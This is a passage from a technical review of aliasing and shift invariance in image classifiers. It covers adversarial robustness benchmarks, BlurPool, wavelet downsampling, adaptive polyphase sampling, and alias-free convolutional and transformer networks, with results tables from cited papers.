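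Wu et al. (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75.0% with a vision transformer, also using images from a diffusion model. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, scored 75.3%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the resulting model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench puts the best known estimate of its robust accuracy at 73.1%, after an attack designed for the modification.

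For ImageNet, where the usual bound is 4/255, the leading result appears to date from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang and Li, 2024) describes a large vision transformer with 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. The result was more than 11 percentage points above the previous record, according to the paper. The model was trained on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. To save computation, most of the training used small 84×84-pixel images, about 5 billion counting repeats.

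Making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Under the L∞ bounds above, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this drop, because a network that stops using non-robust features loses information that helps classify clean images.

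More data and computation probably cannot close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one formula has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the error measure used in training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The fit implies that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

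Part of the limit comes from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or had produced something that looked like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. If people could correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

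Adversarial training can make a network with strides far more robust. Aliasing could still be harmful, since adversarially trained networks also tend to alias less, and that may be part of how they resist attacks. The scaling formulas don't settle the question either, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted them only to WideResNets, which all subsample in the same way. The team expects better architectures to help.

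## What blurring before downsampling changes

If aliasing causes the failures under small shifts, adding a low-pass filter to an ordinary network should reduce them. Early networks blurred a little through average pooling, but most later ones used max-pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang pointed out that a network can combine max-pooling with blurring.

### How BlurPool works

A strided layer is a dense layer followed by subsampling, so Zhang puts a blur between the two. BlurPool is the blur and the subsampling combined into one operation, and it fits each common layer in a slightly different way:

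- **Max-pooling:** take the maximum at every position, then apply BlurPool.
- **Strided convolution:** run the convolution with a stride of 1, apply the ReLU, then apply BlurPool.
- **Average pooling:** replace it with BlurPool, because averaging is already a weak blur.

The filters are sequences such as [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each divided by its sum and applied horizontally and vertically. Engineers call each weight a tap, so [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] has five taps.

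Zhang's example signal is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Its maximum at every position is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and blurring this with [1, 2, 1]/4 gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. A stride of 2 then keeps these values:

| Input | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The blurred outputs are much closer together, and both add up to 3, whereas the unblurred ones add up to 2 and 4. The blurred outputs still differ because this filter only halves the signal's component at 1/4 cycle per sample, the new grid's Nyquist frequency. The 5-tap filter would reduce this component to a quarter of its strength and the 7-tap filter to an eighth.

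The blur has to come after the maximum, because taking a maximum creates new high frequencies. When Zhang put the blur first in a network with 7-tap filters, consistency fell from 98.8% to 98.6% and accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%.

BlurPool adds little running time, about 12% for the 7-tap version in a small VGG network. But Zhang did not blur the first strided convolution in the ResNets and several other ImageNet networks, because that would have meant running the convolution at full resolution, which took too much computation. These networks therefore still downsample without blurring where the feature maps are largest.

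### Results on ImageNet

The table shows how blurring affects ResNet-50. For comparison, it also includes an unblurred ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers. The consistency figures are for crop shifts. ImageNet-C contains photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as by noise, fog or heavy compression. Its mean corruption error (mCE) measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

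| Network | Consistency | Accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 76.4 |
| ResNet-50, 2-tap blur | 90.0% | 76.8% | 75.2 |
| ResNet-50, 3-tap blur | 90.9% | 76.8% | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50, 5-tap blur | 91.3% | 77.0% | 73.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 89.8% | 77.4% | not reported |

Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by 0.6 percentage points, less than even the weakest blur did. The blur also raised accuracy by more than half as much as the extra layers did, without adding any learnable weights. Its accuracy gain surprised Zhang, because blurring discards information.

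Blurring before downsampling made the labels modestly more consistent. Two random crops of the same photograph received different labels 10.8% of the time without the blur and 8.7% with the strongest blur, a reduction of about a fifth.

Zhang also tested the networks on short clips in which a photograph gradually changes. With the 5-tap blur, ResNet-50's answer changed between consecutive frames 22% less often when the picture moved sideways. The reduction was 9% to 17% for eight other kinds of change, including noise, rotation and snow, but the answer changed 4% more often when the brightness varied. The blur helped most with shifts, as the aliasing explanation predicts.

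### Changing the architecture and the training data separately

Zhang's most informative experiment trained VGG13 on CIFAR-10 with and without blur, and with and without random shifts of the training images. The test shifts were cyclic, and the convolutions wrapped around the image edges. The network has five max-pooling layers with a stride of 2, which reduce the 32×32 image to a single position. Without blur, its design therefore doesn't guarantee invariance to any of the 1,023 possible cyclic shifts.

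| Blur | Shifted training images | Consistency | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, randomly shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 88.1% | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| None | Yes | 96.6% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| 5-tap | No | 96.3% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 7-tap | No | 98.1% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 5-tap | Yes | 98.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| 7-tap | Yes | 98.8% | 93.2% | 93.2% |

With the same training images, the 7-tap blur reduced the share of inconsistent answers from 11.9% to 1.9%, which is strong evidence that the architecture is a cause of the failures. Training the original architecture on shifted images reduced the share to 3.4%, so the training data matter too. The blur prevents 84% of the inconsistent answers and the shifted images prevent 71%, so the two remedies overlap heavily.

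Even among networks trained with shift augmentation, the 7-tap blur reduced inconsistent answers from 3.4% to 1.2%. An attacker choosing the worst shift also did less damage to the network with the blur and no augmentation than to the one with augmentation and no blur.

The table doesn't show whether architecture or data matters more. The 5-tap blur did slightly worse than augmentation and the 7-tap blur did better, so the ranking depends on the strength of the filter, and presumably also on how varied the augmentation is.

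The experiment also doesn't isolate aliasing completely. Zhang found that networks trained with BlurPool learn smoother filters in their ordinary convolutions, which could make them less sensitive to small changes of any kind. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment can't show how well either remedy works on unusual images.

Zhang also let training adjust the blur filters, starting from the fixed 3-tap and 5-tap weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% with the 3-tap filter and from 98.4% to 97.3% with the 5-tap filter. The 5-tap drop erased more than half of the consistency gain that blurring had added on top of augmentation. Networks can learn to blur, but ordinary training does little to encourage it, even when the training images include shifts.

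### The failures that remain

Azulay and Weiss ran their own one-pixel tests on ImageNet networks that used Zhang's 5-tap blur. When they moved a small photograph by one pixel on a black background, the top prediction still changed about 15% of the time.

The blurred networks should be compared with the unblurred PyTorch versions, since Zhang built them on those. Without blur, the answers of PyTorch's VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed 18–20% of the time, so the blur appears to have prevented only about a quarter of the failures. The earlier figure of nearly 30% for this protocol came from networks in Keras, another software package. Switching from the Keras ResNet50 to the PyTorch one reduced the failure rate more than blurring did, from 29% to 20%, although the two have nearly the same architecture.

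The blurred networks' robustness to shifts still depended on how typical an image was. Under the crop protocol, they were almost invariant to shifts on images that resembled the training set, but a one-pixel shift changed up to 20% of their predictions on atypical images.

Azulay and Weiss conclude that blurring is only a partial solution, mainly because later nonlinearities can reintroduce aliasing. The unblurred first stride and the weakness of short filters probably also contribute to the aliasing that is left. Because BlurPool reduces aliasing without eliminating it, the remaining failures are poor evidence against the architectural view. A stricter test of that view would require alias-free networks.

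### Where to blur and how much

A stronger filter removes more aliasing but also more detail that the network could use. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) argue that a network needs extra filters only where it can't learn its own. Unlike a 7×7 convolution, a 1×1 convolution can't learn to blur, because it multiplies every frequency by the same amount. The strided 1×1 convolutions in ResNet shortcut connections should therefore benefit most from an added filter.

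One experiment added 3-tap blur filters to one part of ResNet-50 at a time, between the convolution and the subsampling. Without any filters, the network's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.5%.

| Where the filters are | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strided shortcuts | 77.2% |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.9% |
| Max-pooling | 76.6% |
| First convolution (7×7) | 76.1% |
| All convolutional layers | 73.9% |

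Filtering every strided layer except the first convolution gave the best accuracy, 77.5%. Blurring all layers with longer filters, both before and after each convolution, reduced accuracy to about 61%. EfficientNet-B0, whose strided layers already have 3×3 filters, gained only about 0.2 points from extra blur. These results fit the idea that blurring helps where the network cannot otherwise prevent aliasing.

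The gain at the shortcuts may also come partly from keeping information that the shortcuts used to discard. A 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 ignores three out of four positions, while a 3×3 blur before the stride lets all of them contribute. Vasconcelos and colleagues checked whether a wider view of the image could explain their results, but they report no such check for the shortcuts, where the gain was largest.

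Their network had an mCE of 70.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 73.4 for Zhang's. But different training code probably explains much of this gap, because their unfiltered ResNet-50, trained for twice as long, scored 71.2.

*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) varies the strength of the blur instead. Its network predicts a separate small filter for each position and for each of eight groups of feature maps. Each filter's weights are positive and add up to 1, so the filter can be anything from an even average to one with all its weight in the center, which does not blur. In practice, the network blurs busy areas such as foliage strongly and smooth areas lightly.

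The table compares these adaptive filters with fixed ones in ResNet-101. Its last column gives accuracy on video frames, which the networks had not seen in training.

| Filter | Consistency | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Fixed, 3×3 | 91.6% | 78.4% | 68.8% |
| Fixed, 5×5 | 91.8% | 77.7% | 67.0% |
| Adaptive, 3×3 | 91.8% | 79.0% | 69.9% |
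| Adaptive, 5×5 | 92.2% | 78.6% | 69.1% |

The larger fixed filter made the network more consistent than the smaller one but lost the entire gain in accuracy. In Zhang's own tests, though, ResNet-101 kept a gain of about half a point with the 5-tap blur. Adaptive filters avoided most of the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. They added 0.6 to 0.9 points of accuracy over fixed filters of the same size, but only 0.2 to 0.4 points of consistency.

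The adaptive filters contain extra weights, which could raise accuracy by themselves. To test this, Zou and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 from 12.2 to 12.9 million weights, and its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The adaptive filters also slow the network, raising ResNet-101's time per image from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds.

Blurring also helps with tasks that require precise outlines, where one might expect it to do harm. Zou and colleagues had a network outline the objects in two overlapping crops of the same photograph and measured the share of outlines that nearly coincided. It rose from 62.9% without a filter to 66.0% with a fixed filter and 67.0% with adaptive filters. The outlines also became more accurate.

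### Whether accuracy rises because of less aliasing

Zhang describes the gain in ImageNet accuracy as a sign of "effective regularization". Regularization is anything that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. If blurring improves accuracy this way, the improvement is not evidence that aliasing was causing errors on unshifted images.

Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, argue that blurring helps by canceling random variation, not by reducing aliasing. In their view, averaging neighboring values in a feature map works like averaging the predictions of several networks (an ensemble). They also found that blurring makes the training error change more gradually as the weights change, which makes good weights easier to find.

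Park and Kim's main evidence comes from pre-activation networks, which apply the nonlinearity before each convolution instead of after it. Adding a blur alone made these networks less accurate, but accuracy improved when the feature map first passed through a function that removes negative values and limits large ones. They infer that a blur helps only when it averages values that behave like probabilities, as the values in an ordinary ResNet do after rescaling and a ReLU.

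This is a serious objection, but the experiment does not hold aliasing constant. The blur may also prevent less aliasing in a pre-activation network, because a ReLU can come between the blur and the next stride and create new high frequencies.

In Park and Kim's tests on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.9% with a 2-tap blur, but only to 78.4% with a 5-tap one. In Zhang's experiments, consistency mostly kept rising with longer filters. Accuracy therefore does not simply rise with the amount of aliasing removed, although a loss of useful detail could cancel out part of the benefit.

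The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that a blur can also substitute for shifted training images. The 7-tap blur raised accuracy on unshifted images from 91.6% to 93.0% when the network was trained without shifted images, but lowered it slightly, from 93.4% to 93.2%, when training included them. Zhang compares it to built-in augmentation, and a network already trained on shifted images would gain little from the blur.

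On ImageNet, however, blurring helped more when combined with stronger augmentation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that their blur filters added 0.4 points of accuracy to a ResNet-50 with standard training and 1.1 points to one trained with stronger augmentation, which randomly distorts and recolors the images. They also split the test images' frequencies into 16 bands and removed one at a time. The filtered network was more accurate than the unfiltered one whichever band was missing, while augmentation alone helped only when the lowest frequencies were missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that augmentation can't prevent aliasing, but the test measures which frequencies a network relies on, not how much it aliases.

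The evidence that aliasing harms consistency is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harms accuracy. Blurring improves consistency most for shifts, and stronger filters generally improve it more. The accuracy gains are small, depend on the training method and have several plausible causes.

### Keeping the detail instead of blurring it away

Recent work uses wavelets because a blur may discard useful detail. A wavelet layer splits a feature map into four maps of half the width and height, one with the coarse content and three with fine detail in different directions. Together, the four maps contain all the information in the original.

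Yovkochov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Tunable Lifting Scheme for the Convolutional Neural Network*, use such layers for all the downsampling in a ResNet-18 and adjust the wavelets during training. They tested the network on photographs of 47 kinds of texture, such as cracked surfaces, where classification depends heavily on fine detail. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 33.9% correctly, and the best new version classified 46.1% correctly. WaveCNet, an earlier wavelet design that passes on only the coarse map, classified 26.7% correctly.

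The low score for WaveCNet suggests that removing detail can hurt performance when that detail distinguishes the classes. The 46.1% is harder to interpret, because handling four maps instead of one increased the network from 11.7 to 21.5 million weights. Removing detail is not always harmful. When the researchers used the same kinds of network to find defects, WaveCNet did better than the ordinary ResNet-18 on pictures of hazelnuts but worse on pictures of circuit boards.

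Joarder, Tasmi and colleagues (2026) object in *MoWE*, as Zou and colleagues did, that BlurPool treats every part of an image alike. Their network chooses among three fixed wavelets for each region of an ultrasound image. They added this method to U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical images, and measured how well the predicted outlines of tumors and other lesions overlapped the true ones. The overlap score rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points on three datasets and fell by 1.4 points on the fourth, which was the smallest. On two of the three datasets that improved, the gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. The baseline was a U-Net with ordinary max-pooling, so the comparison does not show whether the wavelets are better than a blur.

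Wavelets alone also do not solve the problem of shifts. Simoncelli and colleagues found that the aliasing errors in the separate maps cancel only when the maps are recombined. A classifier does not need to recombine them, so a network can keep all the detail, become more accurate and still change its prediction when the picture moves by one pixel.

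## Networks built to be exactly shift-invariant

BlurPool makes a network more stable under shifts but does not guarantee invariance. *Alias-Free ViT* mentions some methods that do, at least in theory, by converting every image into a standard form that does not change under shifts before it enters the network. Two other approaches change the network but still let it subsample. One chooses the sampling grid based on the image's content, so the grid moves with the image. The other removes aliasing from every layer.

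### Letting the grid follow the picture

A layer with a stride of 2 could keep either the values at even positions or those at odd positions. Ordinary networks always keep the same set. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) chooses between them separately for each feature map it receives:

1. Compute the layer's output at every position.
2. Split the output into the even-position values and the odd-position values.
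3. Compute the norm of each set, for example from the sum of its squares.
4. Keep the set with the larger norm.

The table applies this to the row Mouton and colleagues used to show the effect of a stride. The sum of squares is 2 for the set with the ones and 8 for the set with the twos.

| Shift of the input | Dense output | Even positions | Odd positions | Kept by APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
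| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |

An ordinary stride gives ones, then twos, then ones again. APS gives twos every time.

This works for every whole-pixel cyclic shift. If the row has an even length, moving it by one pixel sends the values in even positions to odd positions and vice versa. The norm of each set does not depend on the order of its values, so the layer selects the same set as before the shift. (An exact tie would be an exception, but ties are rare in real feature maps.) The next layer receives the same values, possibly shifted by a whole number of positions, so the same argument applies to it. Global average pooling then removes any remaining shift.

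In two dimensions, a layer with a stride of 2 can sample any of four grids. A network with five such layers chooses one of the four at each layer, and together these choices cover all 1,024 possible positions of the final grid. The guarantee of shift invariance does not depend on the weights, so it holds even for an untrained network.

A selection rule can be invariant without being useful. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network that always outputs zero, which is perfectly invariant. The paper's method learns from data which set to keep, instead of always keeping the one with the largest norm.

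A network that outputs an image must also put its output in the right position. In the table, the kept values move one place after a shift of one pixel and are in the same place after a shift of two. Because both shifts give the same result, a network that enlarges these values again could put its output in the wrong position. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) adds an upsampling layer whose grid also follows the input, which restores equivariance to whole-pixel shifts.

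APS does not blur, so the values it keeps are as aliased as those in an ordinary network. The aliasing becomes visible when the image shifts by a fraction of a pixel. For example, a wave at 1/4 cycle per sample has the repeating values 1, 0, −1, 0, and APS keeps 1, −1, 1, −1. After a half-pixel shift, the wave's values are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, so the even and odd samples are both 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71. If a ReLU and global average pooling follow, the pooled value drops from 0.5 to 0.35. The two grids are also tied at this point, so a slight further shift can change which one APS keeps.

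Shifts are usually fractional in practice because, as Michaeli and colleagues note, a camera that moves continuously relative to a scene will rarely shift the image by a whole number of pixels.

### Filtering what the nonlinearities add

The approach of removing aliasing from every layer was developed in image generation. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) aimed to fix a fault in StyleGAN2, which generates pictures of faces and animals. In its animations, hair and fur tended to stay at fixed pixel coordinates while the head moved.

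They traced this fault mainly to aliasing. Imperfect upsampling leaves faint traces of the pixel grid in the feature maps, and nonlinearities add other false patterns. Training had amplified these traces into a reference frame to which the network attached its textures. So training may strengthen aliased signals if they help the network with its task.

Their solution treats each feature map as a record of a continuous curve. A nonlinearity applied to the curve itself would be perfectly equivariant, because it acts on each point separately wherever the curve happens to lie. But the resulting curve may contain frequencies that the grid can't represent, and these have to go before anyone samples it again. A computer cannot store the continuous curve, so Karras and colleagues approximate it on a finer grid:

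1. Upsample the feature map, usually by a factor of 2.
2. Apply the nonlinearity on the finer grid.
3. Remove the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent.
4. Subsample back to the original grid.

The approximation is good but never exact for a ReLU. Suppose the input is a cosine at 0.4 cycles per sample. The ReLU turns it into the sum of a constant, the same wave at half strength, and new waves at 2, 4, 6, … times its frequency, with strengths of about 0.21, 0.04, 0.02 and so on. On the original grid, the first new wave, at 0.8, would appear at 0.2. A grid twice as fine can represent 0.8 correctly, so the filter in step 3 removes it. The next wave, at 1.6, is too fast even for the finer grid, so it appears at 0.4 and passes through the filter.

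The table shows the strongest false wave surviving in this example, next to measurements by Karras and colleagues on their own generator. They measured equivariance in decibels by comparing a picture generated from shifted input features with a shifted copy of the original picture. Each additional 10 dB means the mean squared difference is ten times smaller.

| Upsampling factor | Strongest false wave in the example | Equivariance of the generator | Relative training time |
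|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.21 | 40.0 dB | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 66.7 dB | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 74.2 dB | 2.31 |

The filters matter just as much. No short filter has a perfectly sharp cutoff, so one with its cutoff exactly at the Nyquist frequency lets through some of the frequencies just above it. In a step-by-step redesign, wrapping the nonlinearities raised equivariance from 24.6 to 30.6 dB. Moving the cutoffs below the Nyquist frequency in all but the highest-resolution layers raised it to 43.9 dB, and choosing the filters separately for each layer accounted for most of the further rise to 63.0 dB. The lower cutoffs leave those layers with less detail than their grids could hold, but image quality did not suffer. The FID score, where lower is better, was 4.62, compared with 5.14 for StyleGAN2.

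The new generator, StyleGAN3, took 42% more computing time to train at full resolution. Its textures moved with the surfaces they belonged to, but teeth still did not move correctly when a head turned. Karras and colleagues suspect that the cause is the discriminator, the network that scores the generated pictures during training. They had left it unchanged, and it may have learned to give higher scores to pictures with front teeth at particular pixel positions.

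### Why polynomials can be exact

A polynomial of degree d also creates new frequencies, but none higher than d times the signal's highest frequency. For example, squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and cubing triples it. Michaeli and colleagues used this limit to build a nonlinearity that is exactly equivariant to fractional shifts.

Upsampling by a factor of d would make room for all the new frequencies, but a smaller factor is enough. Let B be the Nyquist frequency of the original grid. Upsampling by a factor I gives a sampling rate of 2IB. After the polynomial, the frequencies reach up to dB, and any frequency f that is too high for the finer grid reappears at 2IB − f. The lowest false frequency is therefore 2IB − dB. The filter that follows removes everything from B upward, so the false frequencies do no harm as long as

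2IB − dB ≥ B, which means I ≥ (d + 1)/2.

For degree 2, the factor is 1.5. Squaring the cosine at 0.4 creates a wave at 0.8. On a grid with 1.5 samples per original sample, this wave aliases to 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the filter removes it. Aliasing on the finer grid only affects frequencies that the filter removes.

### An alias-free ConvNeXt

Michaeli and colleagues applied this to the smallest standard version of ConvNeXt and called the result the Alias-Free Convnet (AFC). They changed four parts of the network:

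- **Filter:** Before each stride, the network computes the spectrum of the feature map, sets every frequency that the coarser grid can't represent to zero, and transforms the result back. Unlike BlurPool's short filters, this cuts off exactly at the limit.
- **Nonlinearity:** A polynomial of degree 2 replaces the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU. Training adjusts its coefficients separately for each feature map. The network doubles the resolution around each polynomial, which is more than the required 1.5.
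- **Normalization:** ConvNeXt divides the values at each position by their standard deviation across feature maps. Dividing each position by a different number creates new frequencies, so AFC divides the whole layer by a single number.
- **First layer:** An extra nonlinearity comes before the first stride.

The last change addresses a problem with ConvNeXt's first layer, a convolution of stride 4 with nothing nonlinear before it. Adding a blur filter there would have the same effect as blurring the photograph to a quarter of its resolution, and all later layers would lose the fine detail. Applying a nonlinearity before the filter can preserve some of this detail. For example, squaring a stripe pattern gives a constant plus a wave at twice the frequency. The blur removes the wave but leaves the constant, so later layers can still learn that an area contains fine stripes, though not exactly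 where each stripe lies.

Upsampling a full-size image would take a lot of computation, so the extra nonlinearity multiplies the signal by a blurred copy of itself instead of squaring it. The signal contains frequencies up to 1/2 cycle per pixel and the copy up to 3/8, so their product reaches 7/8. The frequencies above 1/2 alias to 1 − 7/8 = 1/8 and above, which is exactly the range that the filter before a stride of 4 removes.

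The changes in the table are cumulative, and Michaeli and colleagues trained a separate network on ImageNet after each one. The last column gives consistency under half-pixel cyclic shifts.

| Latest change | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ConvNeXt) | 82.12% | 92.0% |
| Polynomial nonlinearities | 81.77% | 92.7% |
| Exact filter before each stride | 78.99% | 96.6% |
| Extra nonlinearity in the first layer | 81.51% | 97.3% |
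| One scale per layer in normalization | 80.66% | 97.0% |
| Upsampling around the polynomials | 81.04% | 100.0% |

The change to normalization caused the largest net loss of accuracy, 0.85 percentage points. Michaeli and colleagues suspect that scaling each position separately had served as an additional nonlinearity that let the network represent more complicated functions. The filters lowered accuracy even more at first, but the extra nonlinearity in the first layer recovered most of the loss. This suggests that the fine detail in the photographs helps classification.

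The drop in accuracy does not seem to come from invariance itself. Accuracy rose by 0.38 points at the last step, which makes the network exactly invariant. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Michaeli and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

The last step also supports Azulay and Weiss's claim that correct blurring cannot completely solve the problem. Before that step, every stride already had an ideal filter, but 3% of the answers still changed when the image moved by half a pixel. Preventing the polynomials from aliasing eliminated all of these failures.

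### The two methods compared

Michaeli and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt with APS and gave all three networks convolutions that wrap around the image edges. The shifts in this table are cyclic.

| | Ordinary ConvNeXt | APS | AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without shifts | 82.12% | 82.11% | 81.04% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 94.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
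| Worst-case shift accuracy, whole-pixel grid | 76.63% | 82.11% | 81.04% |
| Worst-case shift accuracy, half-pixel grid | 73.65% | 79.68% | 81.04% |
| Worst-case shift accuracy, finer fractions | 77.82% | 76.31% | 81.04% |
| Training time | 84 hours | 93 hours | 418 hours |

For whole-pixel shifts, APS is the better choice. It barely reduces accuracy or lengthens training, and an attacker who can only move the picture by whole pixels gains nothing. It also shows that aliasing makes a classifier unstable under whole-pixel shifts only if the grid stays fixed while the picture moves. Because APS matches the ordinary network's accuracy without removing any aliasing, these results give no reason to think that aliasing causes many errors on unshifted photographs.

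With half-pixel shifts, APS loses most of its advantage in consistency. Its worst-case accuracy is still 79.68%, but this test is easy for APS. Although the half-pixel grid contains 3,969 shifts, APS gives the same output for any two that differ by whole pixels, so it can produce only four different outputs per image.

The finer fractions remove this advantage. They include every fraction up to one pixel with a denominator of at most 12, in both directions, which makes 2,116 shifts. No two of them differ by whole pixels in both directions, and APS did worse than the ordinary network, likely because its choice of sampling grid can change abruptly as the picture shifts. The ordinary network scored higher here than on the other two sets of shifts because none of these shifts exceeds one pixel.

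Michaeli and colleagues shifted 64 images by half a pixel and compared each layer's output with its output for the original image, after aligning the two. The values differed by more than 50% on average at every layer of the ordinary network and of APS, while the difference in AFC was practically zero.

Another test used damaged photographs from ImageNet-C. For networks without protection against fractional shifts, the relative loss of accuracy under the worst shift grew from about 5% on clean photographs to as much as 23% on the most heavily damaged ones. Shifts did not reduce AFC's accuracy at any level of damage, although the damage itself did. These results agree with the view that learned invariance weakens on unfamiliar images, which is where a built-in guarantee is most useful.

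AFC's main drawback is that it is slow. It took five times as long to train as the ordinary network, and it needs 9.2 milliseconds to process an image, compared with 1.4. Most of the extra time goes into upsampling and filtering around each nonlinearity. Karras and colleagues made their training about ten times faster by writing a single GPU program for this sequence of operations, and Michaeli and colleagues expect a similar program would speed up AFC.

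### Attention without aliasing

Vision transformers have an additional problem, because attention is itself a source of aliasing. In standard attention, each patch has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a patch's query with the keys of all patches and converts the similarities into weights with the softmax function, which takes their exponentials and divides by the sum. The patch then receives the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form, the output is

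softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V have one row per patch and one column per channel, and d is the number of channels.

Each column of these matrices is a signal across the image, so it has a spectrum and can shift by a fraction of a patch. The exponential in the softmax is nonlinear and creates frequencies with no upper limit. Suppose that every patch has the same query, and that both the similarities and the values are 1, 0, −1, 0. The softmax-weighted average is then 0.46 for every patch. If the image moves by half a patch, the similarities and values become 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and the average becomes 0.43. Both sets of numbers are samples of the same wave, so an equivariant layer would give the same average for both.

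*Alias-Free ViT* avoids the problem by changing the order of multiplication. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV). The matrix KᵀV has one entry for each pair of channels and contains no positions at all. Each entry multiplies a key channel k by a value channel v, position by position, and adds up the products. By Parseval's theorem, this sum can also be computed from the spectra:

kᵀv = (1/2π) ∫ k̂(ω) v̂(ω)* dω,

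where the star marks the complex conjugate. Shifting the image by τ multiplies both spectra by e^{iωτ}. Conjugation turns the second factor into e^{−iωτ}, the two cancel, and the sum stays the same. For the wave in the example, the sum of the products is 2 before the half-patch shift and 2 after it.

KᵀV does not change under shifts, so the network can apply any function to it, even a softmax, and the result will not change either. Multiplying Q by this result mixes Q's channels in proportions that do not depend on the shift. Since every channel of Q shifts with the image, the output does too. The proof assumes that K and V are free of aliasing, so every earlier layer has to be alias-free.

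The transformer XCiT already uses a form of attention that meets these conditions. Its cross-covariance attention computes similarities between channels instead of patches, applies a softmax to them and uses the result to mix the channels of V. *Alias-Free ViT* keeps this layer but filters before every stride, uses AFC's normalization and drops the positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each patch lies.

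XCiT's first stage also suits a shift-invariant design because it reduces resolution gradually. Cutting an image into 16×16 patches in one step would require a filter that removes all frequencies above 1/32 cycle per pixel to prevent aliasing. XCiT reaches the same patch size through several convolutions with small strides and nonlinearities in between, so the network can encode fine detail before each filter removes it.

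The alias-free version is not exactly invariant, because it keeps the GELU and wraps it in upsampling and filtering. Polynomials would have made it exact, apart from rounding errors, but they reduced the accuracy of the smallest model, XCiT-Nano, from 70.4% to 65.8%. Keeping the GELU only in the first stage recovered more than half of the loss. The results for the larger XCiT-Small, again with cyclic shifts, are:

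| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Half-pixel consistency | Worst-case shift accuracy, half-pixel grid | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| APS | 81.3% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free network lost only 0.2 points of accuracy and gained almost 10 points under the worst shift. XCiT-Nano gained more, rising from 52.9% to 69.5% under the worst shift, with no loss of accuracy. These worst-case figures can't be compared directly with those for ConvNeXt, because the shifts here reach only 3 pixels in each direction. Even so, the ordinary XCiT-Small scored lower on this small range of shifts than the ordinary ConvNeXt did on a much larger one, which suggests that XCiT-Small had learned less invariance.

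In further tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, built-in invariance did not help most when training images were scarce. The alias-free XCiT-Small was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one when both had first learned from ImageNet, but 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate when both learned from the small datasets alone.

### Networks that restore images

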